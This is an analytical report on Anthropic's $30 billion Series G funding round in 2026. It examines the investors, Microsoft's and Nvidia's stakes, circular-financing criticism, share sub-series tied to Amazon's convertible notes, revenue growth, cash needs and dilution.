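Nvidia does not name Anthropic in its report, so the figures give only a rough upper limit on its investment. Nvidia recorded $4.9 billion of unrealised gains on all its private shareholdings in the quarter that included Series H. If all of that came from Anthropic, the same division gives an investment of about $3.8 billion. Nvidia had many other private holdings, so the true figure could be much lower. But it might have recorded some of the Anthropic gain in the previous quarter. Its gains for the whole half-year were $7.5 billion, which would raise the limit to $5.9 billion.

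The quarterly figure implies that Microsoft and Nvidia together supplied $2.5 billion to $6.4 billion of Series G, and financial investors supplied the remaining $23.6 billion to $27.5 billion. New demand would then be $13.6 billion to $17.5 billion, or 68% to 87% of the apparent increase. Using the looser ceiling for Nvidia lowers the bottom of that range to 58%. A little of the financial investors' money may not have been new demand, since about $0.8 billion of the Series G shares sold below the main price, probably under older agreements.

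On these estimates, financial investors added roughly $4 billion to $7 billion in the last sixteen days, on top of the $20 billion or so reported on 27 January. Their expected contribution had grown more in the three weeks between the first reports and that date, from $10 billion to $20 billion.

The total, including Microsoft and Nvidia, grew by only a fifth from the 18 January figure of $25 billion to the final $30 billion. But the two companies put in much less than the $15 billion counted in January, and financial investors more than made up the difference. The financial investors' part of the round grew to between 2.4 and 2.7 times the original $10 billion.

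## Who supplied the $30 billion, and how much of it was new money?

Financial investors supplied most of the $30 billion, probably $23.6 billion to $27.5 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia supplied the rest. Nearly all of it was new cash, although Microsoft and Nvidia had promised their part in November. The exception is about $0.8 billion of cheaper shares, which Anthropic probably issued in exchange for old loans. An earlier version of Forge's share record listed about $7 billion of these shares, but Anthropic seems never to have issued most of them.

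### The named investors

Anthropic named 39 investors on 12 February: the two leads, five co-leads, 30 other "significant investors", and Microsoft and Nvidia. The table groups them approximately by type, since firms such as Coatue and Altimeter run both hedge funds and venture funds.

| Kind of investor | Leads and co-leads | Other named investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sovereign and state-backed funds | GIC (lead), MGX | Qatar Investment Authority, Temasek |
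| Hedge funds and trading firms | Coatue (lead), D. E. Shaw Ventures | Appaloosa, D1 Capital Partners, Jane Street, Whale Rock Capital, XN |
| Venture and growth firms | Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ | Accel, Addition, Alpha Wave Global, Altimeter, AMP PBC, Bessemer, General Catalyst, Greenoaks, Insight Partners, Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures, NX1 Capital, Sequoia |
| Asset managers | None | Baillie Gifford, BlackRock funds, Fidelity, Morgan Stanley Investment Management, Sands Capital |
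| Private equity firms | None | Blackstone, TowerBrook, TPG |
| Banks | None | Goldman Sachs (growth equity arm), JPMorganChase |
| Strategic investors | None | Microsoft, Nvidia |

Press reports gave amounts for only a few of these firms, all before the round closed. The reported commitments of GIC, Coatue and ICONIQ total about $4 billion, roughly a sixth of what financial investors supplied. The other 34 named firms would have had to invest an average of about $600 million to $700 million each to make up the rest. That is a lot for firms ranked below MGX, a co-lead that was discussing investing only hundreds of millions. So GIC and Coatue may have raised their commitments, or several firms without a lead title may have invested a billion dollars or more. Investors that Anthropic didn't name could also have supplied part of the difference.

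Many of the investors already owned Anthropic shares. Forge lists 20 key investors in Series F, and 16 of them invested again in Series G. GIC said its leading role built on a significant investment in Series F. But four of the five co-leads (D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund and MGX) do not appear on the Series F list, and neither do Temasek and Sequoia.

Some firms missing from that list had already invested in Anthropic, including Bessemer and Menlo, which took part in Series E. Forge's lists for older rounds also contain at least one probable mistake. They put Coatue in a May 2023 round, but Coatue's founder, Philippe Laffont, said in Anthropic's announcement that the firm first invested in 2025.

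### Sequoia and the convention against backing rivals

Sequoia was not a lead investor, but it received more press attention in January than any other firm. It already owned shares in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and venture firms have traditionally avoided backing direct competitors. Venture investors often sit on a company's board or see its plans and accounts, and founders do not want that information to reach a rival. Sequoia followed this convention in 2020, when it gave up a $21 million investment in the payments start-up Finix after deciding that Finix competed with Stripe, which Sequoia also backed.

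OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said under oath in 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against the company, that OpenAI had told investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made "non-passive" investments in a competitor. He denied that OpenAI had generally forbidden investors in its 2024 round to back competitors.

Under that rule, Sequoia could buy Anthropic shares, and at worst it would lose access to OpenAI's private information. It may not have lost even that access, because $1 billion in Series G would have bought about 0.26% of Anthropic, and a stake of that size without a board seat is normally passive.

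Sequoia had also changed leaders in November 2025, when Roelof Botha stepped down as head of the firm and two partners, Alfred Lin and Pat Grady, took over. In a January headline, The Decoder credited the new leadership with approving the investment. The timing is weak evidence that Botha would have refused, because Anthropic had also become a much larger business in the meantime.

Other investors in Series G had closer ties to Anthropic's rivals. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Microsoft's quarterly report. MGX had invested in both OpenAI and xAI. Sequoia attracted notice mainly because people still expected a traditional venture firm to back only one of several competing companies.

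### What Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to

In the November 2025 agreement, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. In return, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, where it would run Claude on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic said it might contract for up to one gigawatt more. Its $30 billion commitment was six times Microsoft's maximum investment and twice the two companies' combined maximum.

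Neither Microsoft nor Nvidia disclosed in its 2026 securities filings how much it had paid Anthropic by February. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its business partners' filings. Microsoft did not name Anthropic in its 2026 filings. Nvidia named Anthropic only in a quarterly report from November 2025, too early to record a payment into Series G.

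Microsoft was more open about OpenAI. Game Industry Library noted that Microsoft, in its report for the quarter ending in December 2025, said it had paid $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. Microsoft probably disclosed less about Anthropic because Anthropic's yearly commitment is small relative to Microsoft's revenue, at about 2% according to Cape Fear Advisors. Most of the suppliers that did name Anthropic expected it to bring in at least 39% of their revenue.

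Nvidia reported in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, that it put a total of $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds during its last financial year. That year ended on 25 January 2026, two days before the reported first close of Series G. Unless Nvidia paid early, that total includes none of its Series G money.

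The best available estimates are therefore still those based on the gains the two companies recorded after Series H: about $2.5 billion for Microsoft and probably no more than $3.8 billion for Nvidia. On these figures, the two still had at least $8.7 billion of their $15 billion left to invest after February. Forge lists neither among the key investors in Series H, so they may have paid the rest later, in another form, or not at all.

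### Does the money return to the investor as sales?

Critics call such deals circular. Suppose Microsoft pays Anthropic $1 billion for shares, and Anthropic spends it on Azure. Microsoft has its cash back, minus the cost of running the computers. But its accounts look better, because Anthropic's payments count as revenue, while buying the shares is not an expense but an exchange of cash for another asset.

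Money that Nvidia invests in Anthropic can also return to Nvidia through Microsoft. Anthropic can pay Microsoft for Azure services, and Microsoft can pay Nvidia for the hardware it needs to supply them. Nvidia is the main seller of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. Microsoft spent $37.5 billion on capital projects in the last quarter of 2025, and about two-thirds of that went on graphics processors and other hardware, according to GeekWire. Nvidia says in its annual report that its investments include AI model makers that buy its products directly or through cloud companies.

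One objection to this arrangement is that it makes demand look stronger than it is. Microsoft's new commercial bookings rose 230% in the last quarter of 2025, and Converge Digest reported that Microsoft attributed the rise to Azure commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and promised to invest in Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell from the bookings alone how much of that demand would exist if Microsoft had offered no money.

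The arrangement also concentrates risk, because if Anthropic's business failed, Microsoft and Nvidia would lose a customer and the value of their Anthropic shares at the same time. Nvidia warns in the same report that the start-ups it backs may never become profitable.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) covered the criticism two weeks after Series G closed, citing OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave as examples. Nvidia's spending on private companies had grown from $1.5 billion to $17.5 billion in a year.

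The main reply is that Nvidia's investments are small compared with its sales. Even if all $17.5 billion it put into private companies had come back as chip orders, those orders would have made up about 8% of its $215.9 billion revenue that year. This is reassuring about the level of demand but less so about its growth, because $17.5 billion is about a fifth of the year's $85.4 billion increase in revenue. That share is an upper limit, since some of the money went to companies that buy few chips or have not spent it yet.

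If Microsoft invested $2.5 billion in Series G, that would cover one-twelfth of Anthropic's Azure commitment. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors, who don't get the money back from Azure. The commitment would make up less than 5% of the $625 billion of contracted future sales that Microsoft reported at the end of 2025, so the rise in Microsoft's bookings must have come mostly from OpenAI.

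Anthropic's cash position also supports the reply. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. Its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, whereas its operations had been using up cash a year earlier. By 2026, then, customers were paying enough to cover Anthropic's current computing bills, and most of the investors' cash was unspent.

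Positive cash flow is less convincing when a supplier accepts something other than cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a March 2026 agreement under which the chipmaker Broadcom accepts Anthropic's notes instead of cash as rent for its equipment. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of rent this way, and it normally adds the 9% interest to the debt instead of paying it. The agreement came after Series G but fits the critics' description better than Series G does, because Broadcom can record rent from a customer to which it is lending the rent.

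Circular financing explains little of Series G. Microsoft and Nvidia probably supplied between 8% and 21% of the money, and most of the other investors had nothing to sell Anthropic on a comparable scale. The criticism applies more strongly to Anthropic's later commitments. Its amended prospectus put infrastructure commitments at about $895 billion, according to a news summary on Forge's page. Anthropic can meet them only if its sales keep growing quickly or investors and suppliers keep financing it.

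### What Anthropic's charter allowed it to sell

The announcement gives the $30 billion as a single sum, but Anthropic divided the Series G shares into up to five sub-series, some priced far below the main price of $259.14. Forge collects these details from the charters that companies file with state authorities. A charter caps the number of shares in each class but does not show how many the company sold.

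Forge's figures for Series G changed over the year. *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT)*, an unofficial copy of a finance page from spring 2026, preserves two early sets. The copy warrants some caution, though its figures for Series E and Series F match those on Forge's own page. The last column below comes directly from Forge, as of 30 October.

| Sub-series | Price per share | Entry dated 26 January | Entry dated 12 February, spring version | Entry dated 12 February, October version |
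| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-1 | $259.14 | $15.50 billion | $15.04 billion | $15.16 billion |
| G-2 | $259.14 | $8.00 billion | $7.76 billion | $14.06 billion |
| G-3 | $20.93 | $2.62 billion | $2.54 billion | $0.28 billion |
| G-4 | $233.22 | $0.77 billion | $0.75 billion | $0.50 billion |
| G-5 | $50.48 | $4.02 billion | $3.90 billion | Not listed |
| Total | | $30.9 billion | $30.0 billion | $30.0 billion |

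The two versions give very different figures for 12 February. In the spring version, investors bought $22.8 billion of shares at the full price and $7.2 billion at lower prices. In the October version, those amounts are $29.2 billion and $0.8 billion.

The spring version probably doesn't describe what Anthropic sold. Each of its five amounts is 3% smaller than the January amount for the same sub-series, and real sales would not fall short of the maximum by the same percentage in every sub-series. Forge probably took the maximum amounts in the January charter, which totaled $30.9 billion, and reduced each by 3% to match the $30 billion that Anthropic announced.

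Forge seems to have adjusted the October version in a similar way. Multiplying its share counts by the exact prices gives $30 billion for Series G, $13 billion for Series F and $65 billion for Series H, each to within the price of one share. Dozens of investors buying at several prices would be unlikely to produce such round totals three times.

Forge probably started from the announced figure, so its total doesn't independently confirm that Anthropic raised $30 billion. The proportions between the classes are more informative. The October version gives different proportions from the January charter, so Forge must have used a newer document, probably the charter for Series H. When a company adds a new series, it usually reduces the maximum for each older series to the number of shares it actually issued, which would make the October version much closer to the real sales.

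The January charter suggests that the round grew late. It authorized $30.9 billion of shares, but only $23.5 billion of that was at the full price. Financial investors were reported the next day to be providing about $20 billion, which would have left $3.5 billion for Microsoft and Nvidia. If Anthropic eventually sold $29.2 billion at the full price, it must have amended the charter again to allow at least $5.7 billion more. The full-price limit is better evidence of the timing than the $30.9 billion total, which makes it look as if Anthropic had already prepared for a $30 billion round by 26 January.

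Anthropic might have created the G-2 class for Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies often create two share classes at the same price when only one has voting rights, and Anthropic's strategic business partners are the main holders of its nonvoting common stock, according to its prospectus. The October figure of $14.06 billion is also close to the $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised.

But the two companies cannot have bought all of the G-2 shares, because a $14.06 billion investment would have gained about $17.9 billion at the Series H price, far more than the gains they recorded. If G-2 is a nonvoting class, financial investors must own much of it.

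### Shares issued for old loans

The three low prices suggest that Anthropic created G-3, G-4 and G-5 for convertible notes. Outsiders cannot look up all the conversion prices to confirm this, because Anthropic blacked out several of them in the contracts it filed with its prospectus, as Rijo noted.

Two of the Series G prices had appeared before. Anthropic had also sold shares at $20.93 in Series E and Series F, far below what other investors were paying, which suggests an earlier agreement. The G-5 price, $50.48, is exactly 10% below the main Series E price. It matches the price of a sub-series that Forge dates to November 2024, with Amazon as the only investor.

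The G-4 price, $233.22, is likewise exactly 10% below the main Series G price. Lenders often receive a discount like this on the next round because they supplied money before the company agreed a price with other investors. If G-4 reflects such a discount, its lender paid Anthropic before February, so the $0.5 billion was not new cash in Series G.

Amazon confirmed part of this explanation. It recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, $12.3 billion of them from revaluing its holdings. Amazon attributed the increase to Series G and to the conversion of some of its notes into preferred shares (Fortune, 2026). So at least some notes became shares at about the time of the round, although Anthropic's announcement does not name Amazon as an investor.

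Amazon kept most of its notes, however. Cape Fear Advisors found that every Anthropic note still outstanding on 30 September belonged to Amazon. Anthropic valued those notes at $130.5 billion, or about $70.91 for each share they could convert into. That implies 1.84 billion shares, or 184 million before Anthropic's ten-for-one share split that month.

This number helps to explain what happened to G-5. Forge's record of Series H again lists shares at $20.93 and $50.48, 163 million in total. But Forge seems to have scaled down its Series H figures to reach exactly $65 billion. The amount at $50.48 fell 11%, from $4.02 billion in the January charter to $3.57 billion in the Series H record. If the true maximum at that price did not change, Forge scaled down the Series H figures by 11%. Reversing that reduction for both low prices gives about 184 million shares, almost exactly the number Amazon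 could still obtain from its notes.

The match would be a remarkable coincidence if these classes had some other purpose. Most likely, Anthropic reserved the cheap shares for Amazon in January, Amazon converted only a few of its notes, and Anthropic reserved the remainder again for Series H. That would explain why G-5 disappears from the October version of Series G and why G-3 shrinks from $2.62 billion to $0.28 billion.

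The share counts do not match exactly. By the same calculation, the room for shares at $20.93 fell by about 21 million between January and May, but the October version of G-3 has only 13 million shares. If Amazon converted all 21 million in Series G, the low-priced shares in the round would total about $0.9 billion instead of $0.8 billion.

Amazon may have converted so few notes because of a limit on its ownership. The contracts filed with the prospectus cap its stake at 12%. If a similar cap already applied in February, Amazon could convert more notes only as share sales to other investors reduced its percentage stake. Converting a little in each round would also explain why the $20.93 price recurs.

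Converting notes into shares brings in little or no cash but can add many shares. The 13.3 million G-3 shares account for only $278 million of the $30 billion in Forge's record, but they were worth $3.4 billion at the main Series G price. The low-priced shares in the January charter would have totaled about 208 million, worth $54 billion, if Anthropic had issued them all. Existing owners would have expected at least some of these shares, because companies and investors usually count convertible notes as shares when they agree on a price.

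Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's reported loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 mainly to the unconverted notes. Anthropic has to record them as a debt at their current value, so the debt grows whenever the company becomes more valuable, even though no cash leaves the company.

If the October proportions are right, at least $29.2 billion of the $30 billion was cash that investors paid for new shares. The figure could be the full $30 billion, because Anthropic did not say whether its announced total included converted notes. If the notes were in addition to that total, Forge's adjustment would hide the difference.

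## Why did investors offer more than $10 billion, and why did Anthropic accept it?

Investors probably wanted far more than $10 billion of shares from the start, and Anthropic's sales then accelerated while the round was open. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement why it took more than it first sought, and its accounts suggest it could have paid its bills until the end of June 2026 without the money. It most likely wanted a reserve for large computing contracts it expected to sign later, but this is an inference from what it did afterwards.

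### Sales growth while the round was open

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion on 12 February, a 56% increase in six weeks. That is roughly 37% a month, compared with about 14% a month between August and December. Growth stayed fast after the round, according to a Bloomberg report from early March and Anthropic's own figures for April and May. *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (Small, 2026) relayed the Bloomberg report, and Willison collected Anthropic's figures.

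The share price stayed the same while revenue grew, so investors who joined the round late got more revenue per dollar invested. The table shows the $350 billion valuation divided by the revenue run rate on each date. The figure for 27 January is an estimate that assumes steady growth between New Year and 12 February.

| Date | Run rate | $350 billion as a multiple of run rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
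| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | 39 |
| 27 January 2026 | About $12 billion (estimate) | 29 |
| 12 February | $14 billion | 25 |
| Early March | More than $19 billion | About 18 |
| 6 April | More than $30 billion | Less than 12 |
| May | More than $47 billion | Less than 8 |

Even 25 times revenue was expensive. Ji (2026), in *Anthropic is now worth $380 billion*, found that Mastercard had the lowest revenue of any American listed company worth at least $380 billion. Its revenue was about $33 billion, more than double Anthropic's run rate. Series G investors were paying for future growth, so a faster pace would have mattered a lot to them.

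The prospectus supports the company's run-rate figures. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, or $18.9 billion at an annual rate. That is about what one would expect if the run rate rose from $9 billion to about $30 billion over the quarter.

Claude Code contributed at least a quarter of the $5 billion increase in Anthropic's run-rate revenue up to 12 February. Anthropic put the tool's run-rate revenue at more than $2.5 billion, over twice its level at the start of the year, so it had added at least $1.25 billion. Its weekly users had doubled in the same period, and business subscriptions had quadrupled.

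Anthropic also announced that more than 500 customers were each spending at an annual rate of over $1 million, and that eight of the ten largest American companies by revenue used Claude. These figures are weaker evidence of why the round grew. Anthropic compared the 500 customers with the dozen it had two years earlier, so the increase could have come almost entirely before January.

The investors who settled the price by 7 January could have seen little of the acceleration. Run rate covers the last 28 days of usage, and on 7 January 21 of those days fell in December. But they did know the earlier trend. According to Jain's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion*, Reuters had reported in October that Anthropic was on course for a run rate of $9 billion by the end of 2025 and was aiming for as much as $26 billion in 2026. The $9 billion at New Year was therefore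 no surprise. By 12 February, an eighth of the way through the year, the run rate had risen almost a third of the way from $9 billion to $26 billion.

Faster growth is the best-documented explanation for the extra demand, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Stock News had reported by 22 January that backers had committed more than the original target. Anthropic had only three weeks of January sales to show them by then, so many of those investors must have wanted shares because of the 2025 figures.

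### How much did investors want to buy?

One investor in the round said demand was five or six times the original goal, according to eWEEK. That would be $50 billion to $60 billion. Fintool's *Anthropic Closes $10-15B Funding Round at $350B Valuation* (2026) reports that one investor told the *Financial Times* demand was as much as six times the goal. Both sites were almost certainly repeating the same remark, so the figure comes from one person.

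That person had an interest in making the round look popular. The $50 billion to $60 billion may also include interest that investors would not have turned into signed commitments. Investors who expect to receive only part of what they ask for have a reason to ask for more than they want.

Bloomberg also reported excess interest but gave no number. Even if only half the claimed demand was real, investors would have offered $25 billion to $30 billion, roughly as much as financial investors supplied. Anthropic, not its investors, therefore probably decided the size of the round. If all the claimed demand was real, the company turned away more than $20 billion.

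The multiple also looks large partly because the $10 billion target was small for Anthropic, which had raised $13 billion in Series F at about half the valuation. The reported amount for Series F also started low, at $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic may prefer to set a target it is sure to reach and then enlarge the round, which avoids the embarrassment of falling short and lets it choose among investors. But two rounds are weak evidence of such a habit, and ordinary caution about demand would produce the same pattern.

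### Costs, new products and falling software shares

Some January news should have put investors off. On 22 January, Deep News' *Revenue Soars as Anthropic Lowers Gross Margin Forecast* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected a 2025 gross margin of 40% on sales to businesses and developers. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The forecast was ten percentage points below an earlier one because running the models on Google's and Amazon's servers had cost more than expected.

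Five days later, *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* (Muppidi, 2026) reported that the company now expected revenue of as much as $18 billion in 2026 and $55 billion in 2027. But it had also pushed back the date when it expected to bring in more cash than it spent. iTiger's *Claude and ClawdBot Ignite AI Agent Frenzy* gives the new date as 2028, a year later than before.

Neither report is likely to have changed many investors' minds. Anthropic had made the margin forecast in December, so investors who examined its books had probably already seen it. The revenue forecast was only a little above what the October goal implied. If the run rate had climbed steadily from $9 billion to $26 billion over 2026, revenue for the year would have been about $16 billion. The forecast story also can't have caused the doubling, because the *Financial Times* reported the $20 billion on the day the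 story was published, though investors may have seen the forecast itself earlier.

Anthropic launched more than thirty products and features in January. The best known was Cowork, which applies Claude Code's methods to office work other than programming. Cowork may have impressed investors before 27 January, but Anthropic published no sales figures for it, so there is no way to measure its effect.

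The dates are clearer for the Cowork plugins, which adapt the tool to jobs such as sales, legal work and financial analysis. Anthropic released eleven on 30 January, and shares in legal-software and publishing companies fell sharply soon afterwards, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic raised $30 billion in a Series G round*. Reuters, in a story carried by LexisNexis (2026), wrote that the plugins triggered a worldwide fall in software shares, while Ji wrote only that Anthropic's products had contributed to it. Ji's claim is safer because Outlook Business noted that software shares had already been under pressure.

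The fall cannot explain why the financial investors' part of the round doubled, because the *Financial Times* had reported the $20 billion figure three days before the plugins appeared. At most, it helps explain the $4 billion to $7 billion that these investors probably added afterwards. The same is true of Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic released about a week before the announcement.

Falling software shares could plausibly have attracted money to Anthropic in two ways. The decline suggested that customers might move spending from traditional software to Claude, and a fund that owned software shares could buy Anthropic shares as protection against further losses. But the lead investors mentioned neither reason in their statements on 12 February. Philippe Laffont of Coatue praised Anthropic's focus on coding and its progress toward large-scale adoption, while Choo Yong Cheen of GIC called it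 the leader in AI for businesses. Investors' promotional statements are weak evidence of their motives, though these two are consistent with the sales figures.

### Buying before the stock-market listing

Investors may also have wanted to buy shares before Anthropic went public. A large fund may not get as many shares as it wants in a public offering, and it may have to pay more for them. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus lists Wilson Sonsini among the company's lawyers, which supports a December *Financial Times* report that the law firm was preparing a possible listing.

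The preparations were public a month before the $10 billion reports, so they can help explain why demand was high on 7 January but not why it grew afterwards. Nobody knew then that Anthropic would sell another private round in May, so many investors may have treated Series G as their last chance to invest privately. That is a reasonable guess based on the timing, but neither lead investor gave it as a reason.

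### What Anthropic planned to do with the money

The announcement lists research on new models, product development and more computing infrastructure as uses for the $30 billion, but gives no amount for any of them. GIC described the purposes in almost identical words, so its statement isn't independent confirmation. According to eWEEK, Anthropic had also wanted the original $10 billion for new models and computing infrastructure, so the stated uses don't explain why it needed three times as much.

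Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, came closest to giving an official reason for the round's size, saying the fundraising reflected the "incredible demand" from customers. More use of Claude requires more computing, which a company may need cash for before its customers pay. But Rao did not say that Anthropic had raised its target for this reason.

Investors' money could fill a gap in Anthropic's January spending plan. iTiger reported that Anthropic expected to spend $12 billion on training models in 2026 and about $7 billion on running them. The total, about $19 billion, was about $1 billion more than its best-case revenue forecast, before salaries and other costs. But the original funding plan might have covered the gap, since it would have brought in $10 billion from financial investors and up to $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia.

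Another possible explanation is that Anthropic kept roughly the same overall target but replaced delayed money from Microsoft and Nvidia with money from other investors. On 18 January it was reportedly aiming for about $25 billion in total. Microsoft and Nvidia probably supplied only $2.5 billion to $6.4 billion of the round, so other investors would have had to supply $18.6 billion to $22.5 billion to reach that target. On 27 January the *Financial Times* put the other investors' share at about $20 billion, according to Bloomberg.

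The 26 January charter fits this account because it left room for only about $3.5 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia. The match could still be a coincidence, because the estimates for both companies are rough and press reports attributed the increase to investors' enthusiasm. Replacing delayed money also would not explain the last $5 billion.

### What rivals were raising

Anthropic's competitors were raising similar sums. xAI closed its $20 billion round at a valuation of more than $230 billion days before the 7 January reports, according to Fintool's *Anthropic Nears $350 Billion Valuation in $10 Billion Mega-Round* (2026). The article also cites an estimate by the data company PitchBook that AI companies raised $222 billion in 2025, more than double the 2024 total. In January OpenAI was discussing raising up to $30 billion more from the Japanese investment group SoftBank, at a valuation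 of about $830 billion, according to the Reuters story on LexisNexis.

These companies compete for the same chips, data centers and researchers, so Anthropic had reason to worry about having much less money than its rivals. But xAI had finished its round before Anthropic's target became public, and Anthropic still asked for only $10 billion. The timing of the OpenAI talks fits the increase better. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the press reports about the round say that the company enlarged it in response, so only the timing supports this explanation.

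### Did Anthropic need the cash?

The prospectus gives the strongest evidence that Anthropic did not need the money. Mowshowitz concluded from the $141 billion raised and $131 billion on hand that the company had "spent very little money". Rijo gives more precise figures of $141.1 billion raised and $131.7 billion on hand, with $112.4 billion of the latter in cash and the rest in short-term investments. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that, among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more.

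The $9.4 billion difference is roughly how much of the investors' money Anthropic had used up after counting its other income. Its total spending was higher, because it also spent most of what its customers paid. Its operating expenses for the first half of 2026 alone were about $17 billion.

Both figures are also from 30 June, more than four months after Series G closed. By then Anthropic had raised another $65 billion in Series H, so they don't show how much it had in January. But they allow a simple test of whether it needed Series G:

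$131.7 billion − $65 billion (Series H) − $30 billion (Series G) ≈ $37 billion.

Anthropic probably did not need Series G to pay its bills in the first half of 2026. If it had sold no shares in Series G or Series H and everything else had stayed the same, it would still have had about $37 billion at the end of June. Some of that could have come from other financing during the half-year, but the figure would be higher if any Series H money arrived after June.

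This conclusion depends on hindsight. In January the company expected at most $18 billion of revenue for the year, but it took in $16.3 billion by the end of June. It had expected to use up cash until 2028, but its operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, the first positive figure it had reported, according to Nolan. Franzen (2026) noted in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company attributed some of the improvement to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. Managers who believed the January forecast had good reason to want more cash than the company turned out to need.

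The argument on the other side is based on Anthropic's computing commitments. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion and expected Anthropic to need still more. That was an outside estimate, because the October prospectus left the total blank (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with leases of computing chips. On 2 November Anthropic gave its own total as about $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That total included some contracts signed after September, which may be why it exceeded the estimates.

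The $131.7 billion is only about 15% of that total. A single equipment lease requires rent of $125.2 billion over five years, nearly as much as all the cash Anthropic held in June. The company must pay for much of the computing even if it doesn't use it, while many of its customers can cut their spending at short notice. Kahn reported that, as of June, customers had contractually committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Franzen added that failing to meet some obligations could put Anthropic in default on other contracts.

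The comparison overstates the shortage, because the payments are spread over about two decades and Anthropic expects to make most of them from future sales. The company acknowledged in the prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet them. Williams concluded that Anthropic could easily afford the commitments if revenue kept growing exponentially, but might struggle if demand leveled off. In that case, the cash reserve would give the company time to adjust, though it couldn't cover all the payments.

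Anthropic also reported most of these commitments long after February. Its best-known public obligation when Series G closed was the $30 billion Azure agreement. In mid-2026 the investment firm InterCapital could find public figures for only at least about $145 billion, covering Amazon and SpaceX. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports that a late-September draft of the prospectus put the total at $518 billion. These totals cover different sets of contracts, so part of the increase comes from better disclosure. But Anthropic was clearly not trying to pay the $895 billion in February.

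The money may instead have helped Anthropic sign the contracts, because a supplier that builds data centers for one customer wants assurance that the customer can pay. Long contracts also save money. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term agreements, which it said cost significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year agreements. But it had held more than $130 billion just before, so a lack of cash cannot explain why it rented at those prices. A shortage of available computers is a more likely reason, since Anthropic said that cloud providers had at times been unwilling to supply as much as it wanted.

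Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H in May, when it had probably spent little or none of its Series G cash, which suggests that it wanted a large reserve and was willing to take money when investors offered it. Fortune (2026) described demand for the Series H as relentless. But investors' enthusiasm can fade quickly, and even in February they were investing despite shaky markets and worries about runaway spending on AI, as Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) noted. A company that expected to need tens of billions of dollars within a few years had reason to take the money early, even though this diluted its existing owners.

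## Why did the round grow in size while its price stayed the same?

The price most likely stayed the same because Anthropic and its lead investors settled it in early January, before most of the money had arrived. When more investors wanted to buy, the company could sell them extra shares at that price without reopening the terms. Anthropic does not seem to have explained publicly why it didn't ask for a higher price. Later share prices make the Series G price look very low, but they reflect sales growth that nobody could count on in January.

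### One price throughout the round

The $380 billion valuation announced in February is January's $350 billion plus the $30 billion of new money, and the share price behind both figures is the same. Share records also show no change in price. *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT)*, the unofficial copy of a finance page, lists the main Series G shares at $259.14 in its entry dated 26 January, the day before the reported first close. Forge lists them at the same price on 12 February.

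The share price had already risen 84% between Series F and Series G, from $140.97. The headline valuation rose more, by 108% from $183 billion to $380 billion, because the number of shares also grew. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 1.30 billion shares after Series F and 1.47 billion after Series G.

Based on those share counts, about $153 billion of the $197 billion increase came from the higher price on shares that already existed after Series F. About $14 billion came from shares that Anthropic added between the rounds, and the other $30 billion was the new money.

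### What the larger round cost existing owners

The table sets the dilution at each size of the round beside an imaginary round at a higher price, in the last row.

| New money | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | New investors' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | $350 billion | $360 billion | 2.8% |
| $20 billion | $350 billion | $370 billion | 5.4% |
| $25 billion | $350 billion | $375 billion | 6.7% |
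| $30 billion | $350 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| $30 billion | $450 billion | $480 billion | 6.3% |

The size of the round affected existing owners' stakes more than the price did. Raising $30 billion instead of $10 billion reduced their combined stake by an additional 5.1 percentage points. A pre-money valuation of $450 billion would have made that reduction only 1.6 points smaller. To raise $30 billion while selling 2.8% of the company, the same share as in a $10 billion round, Anthropic would have needed a pre-money valuation of $1.05 trillion.

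Still, 1.6 points of a company this large is worth billions of dollars. At a $450 billion valuation, the share price would have been about $333, and Anthropic would have sold 90 million shares instead of 116 million. The extra 26 million shares were worth $6.7 billion at the Series G price.

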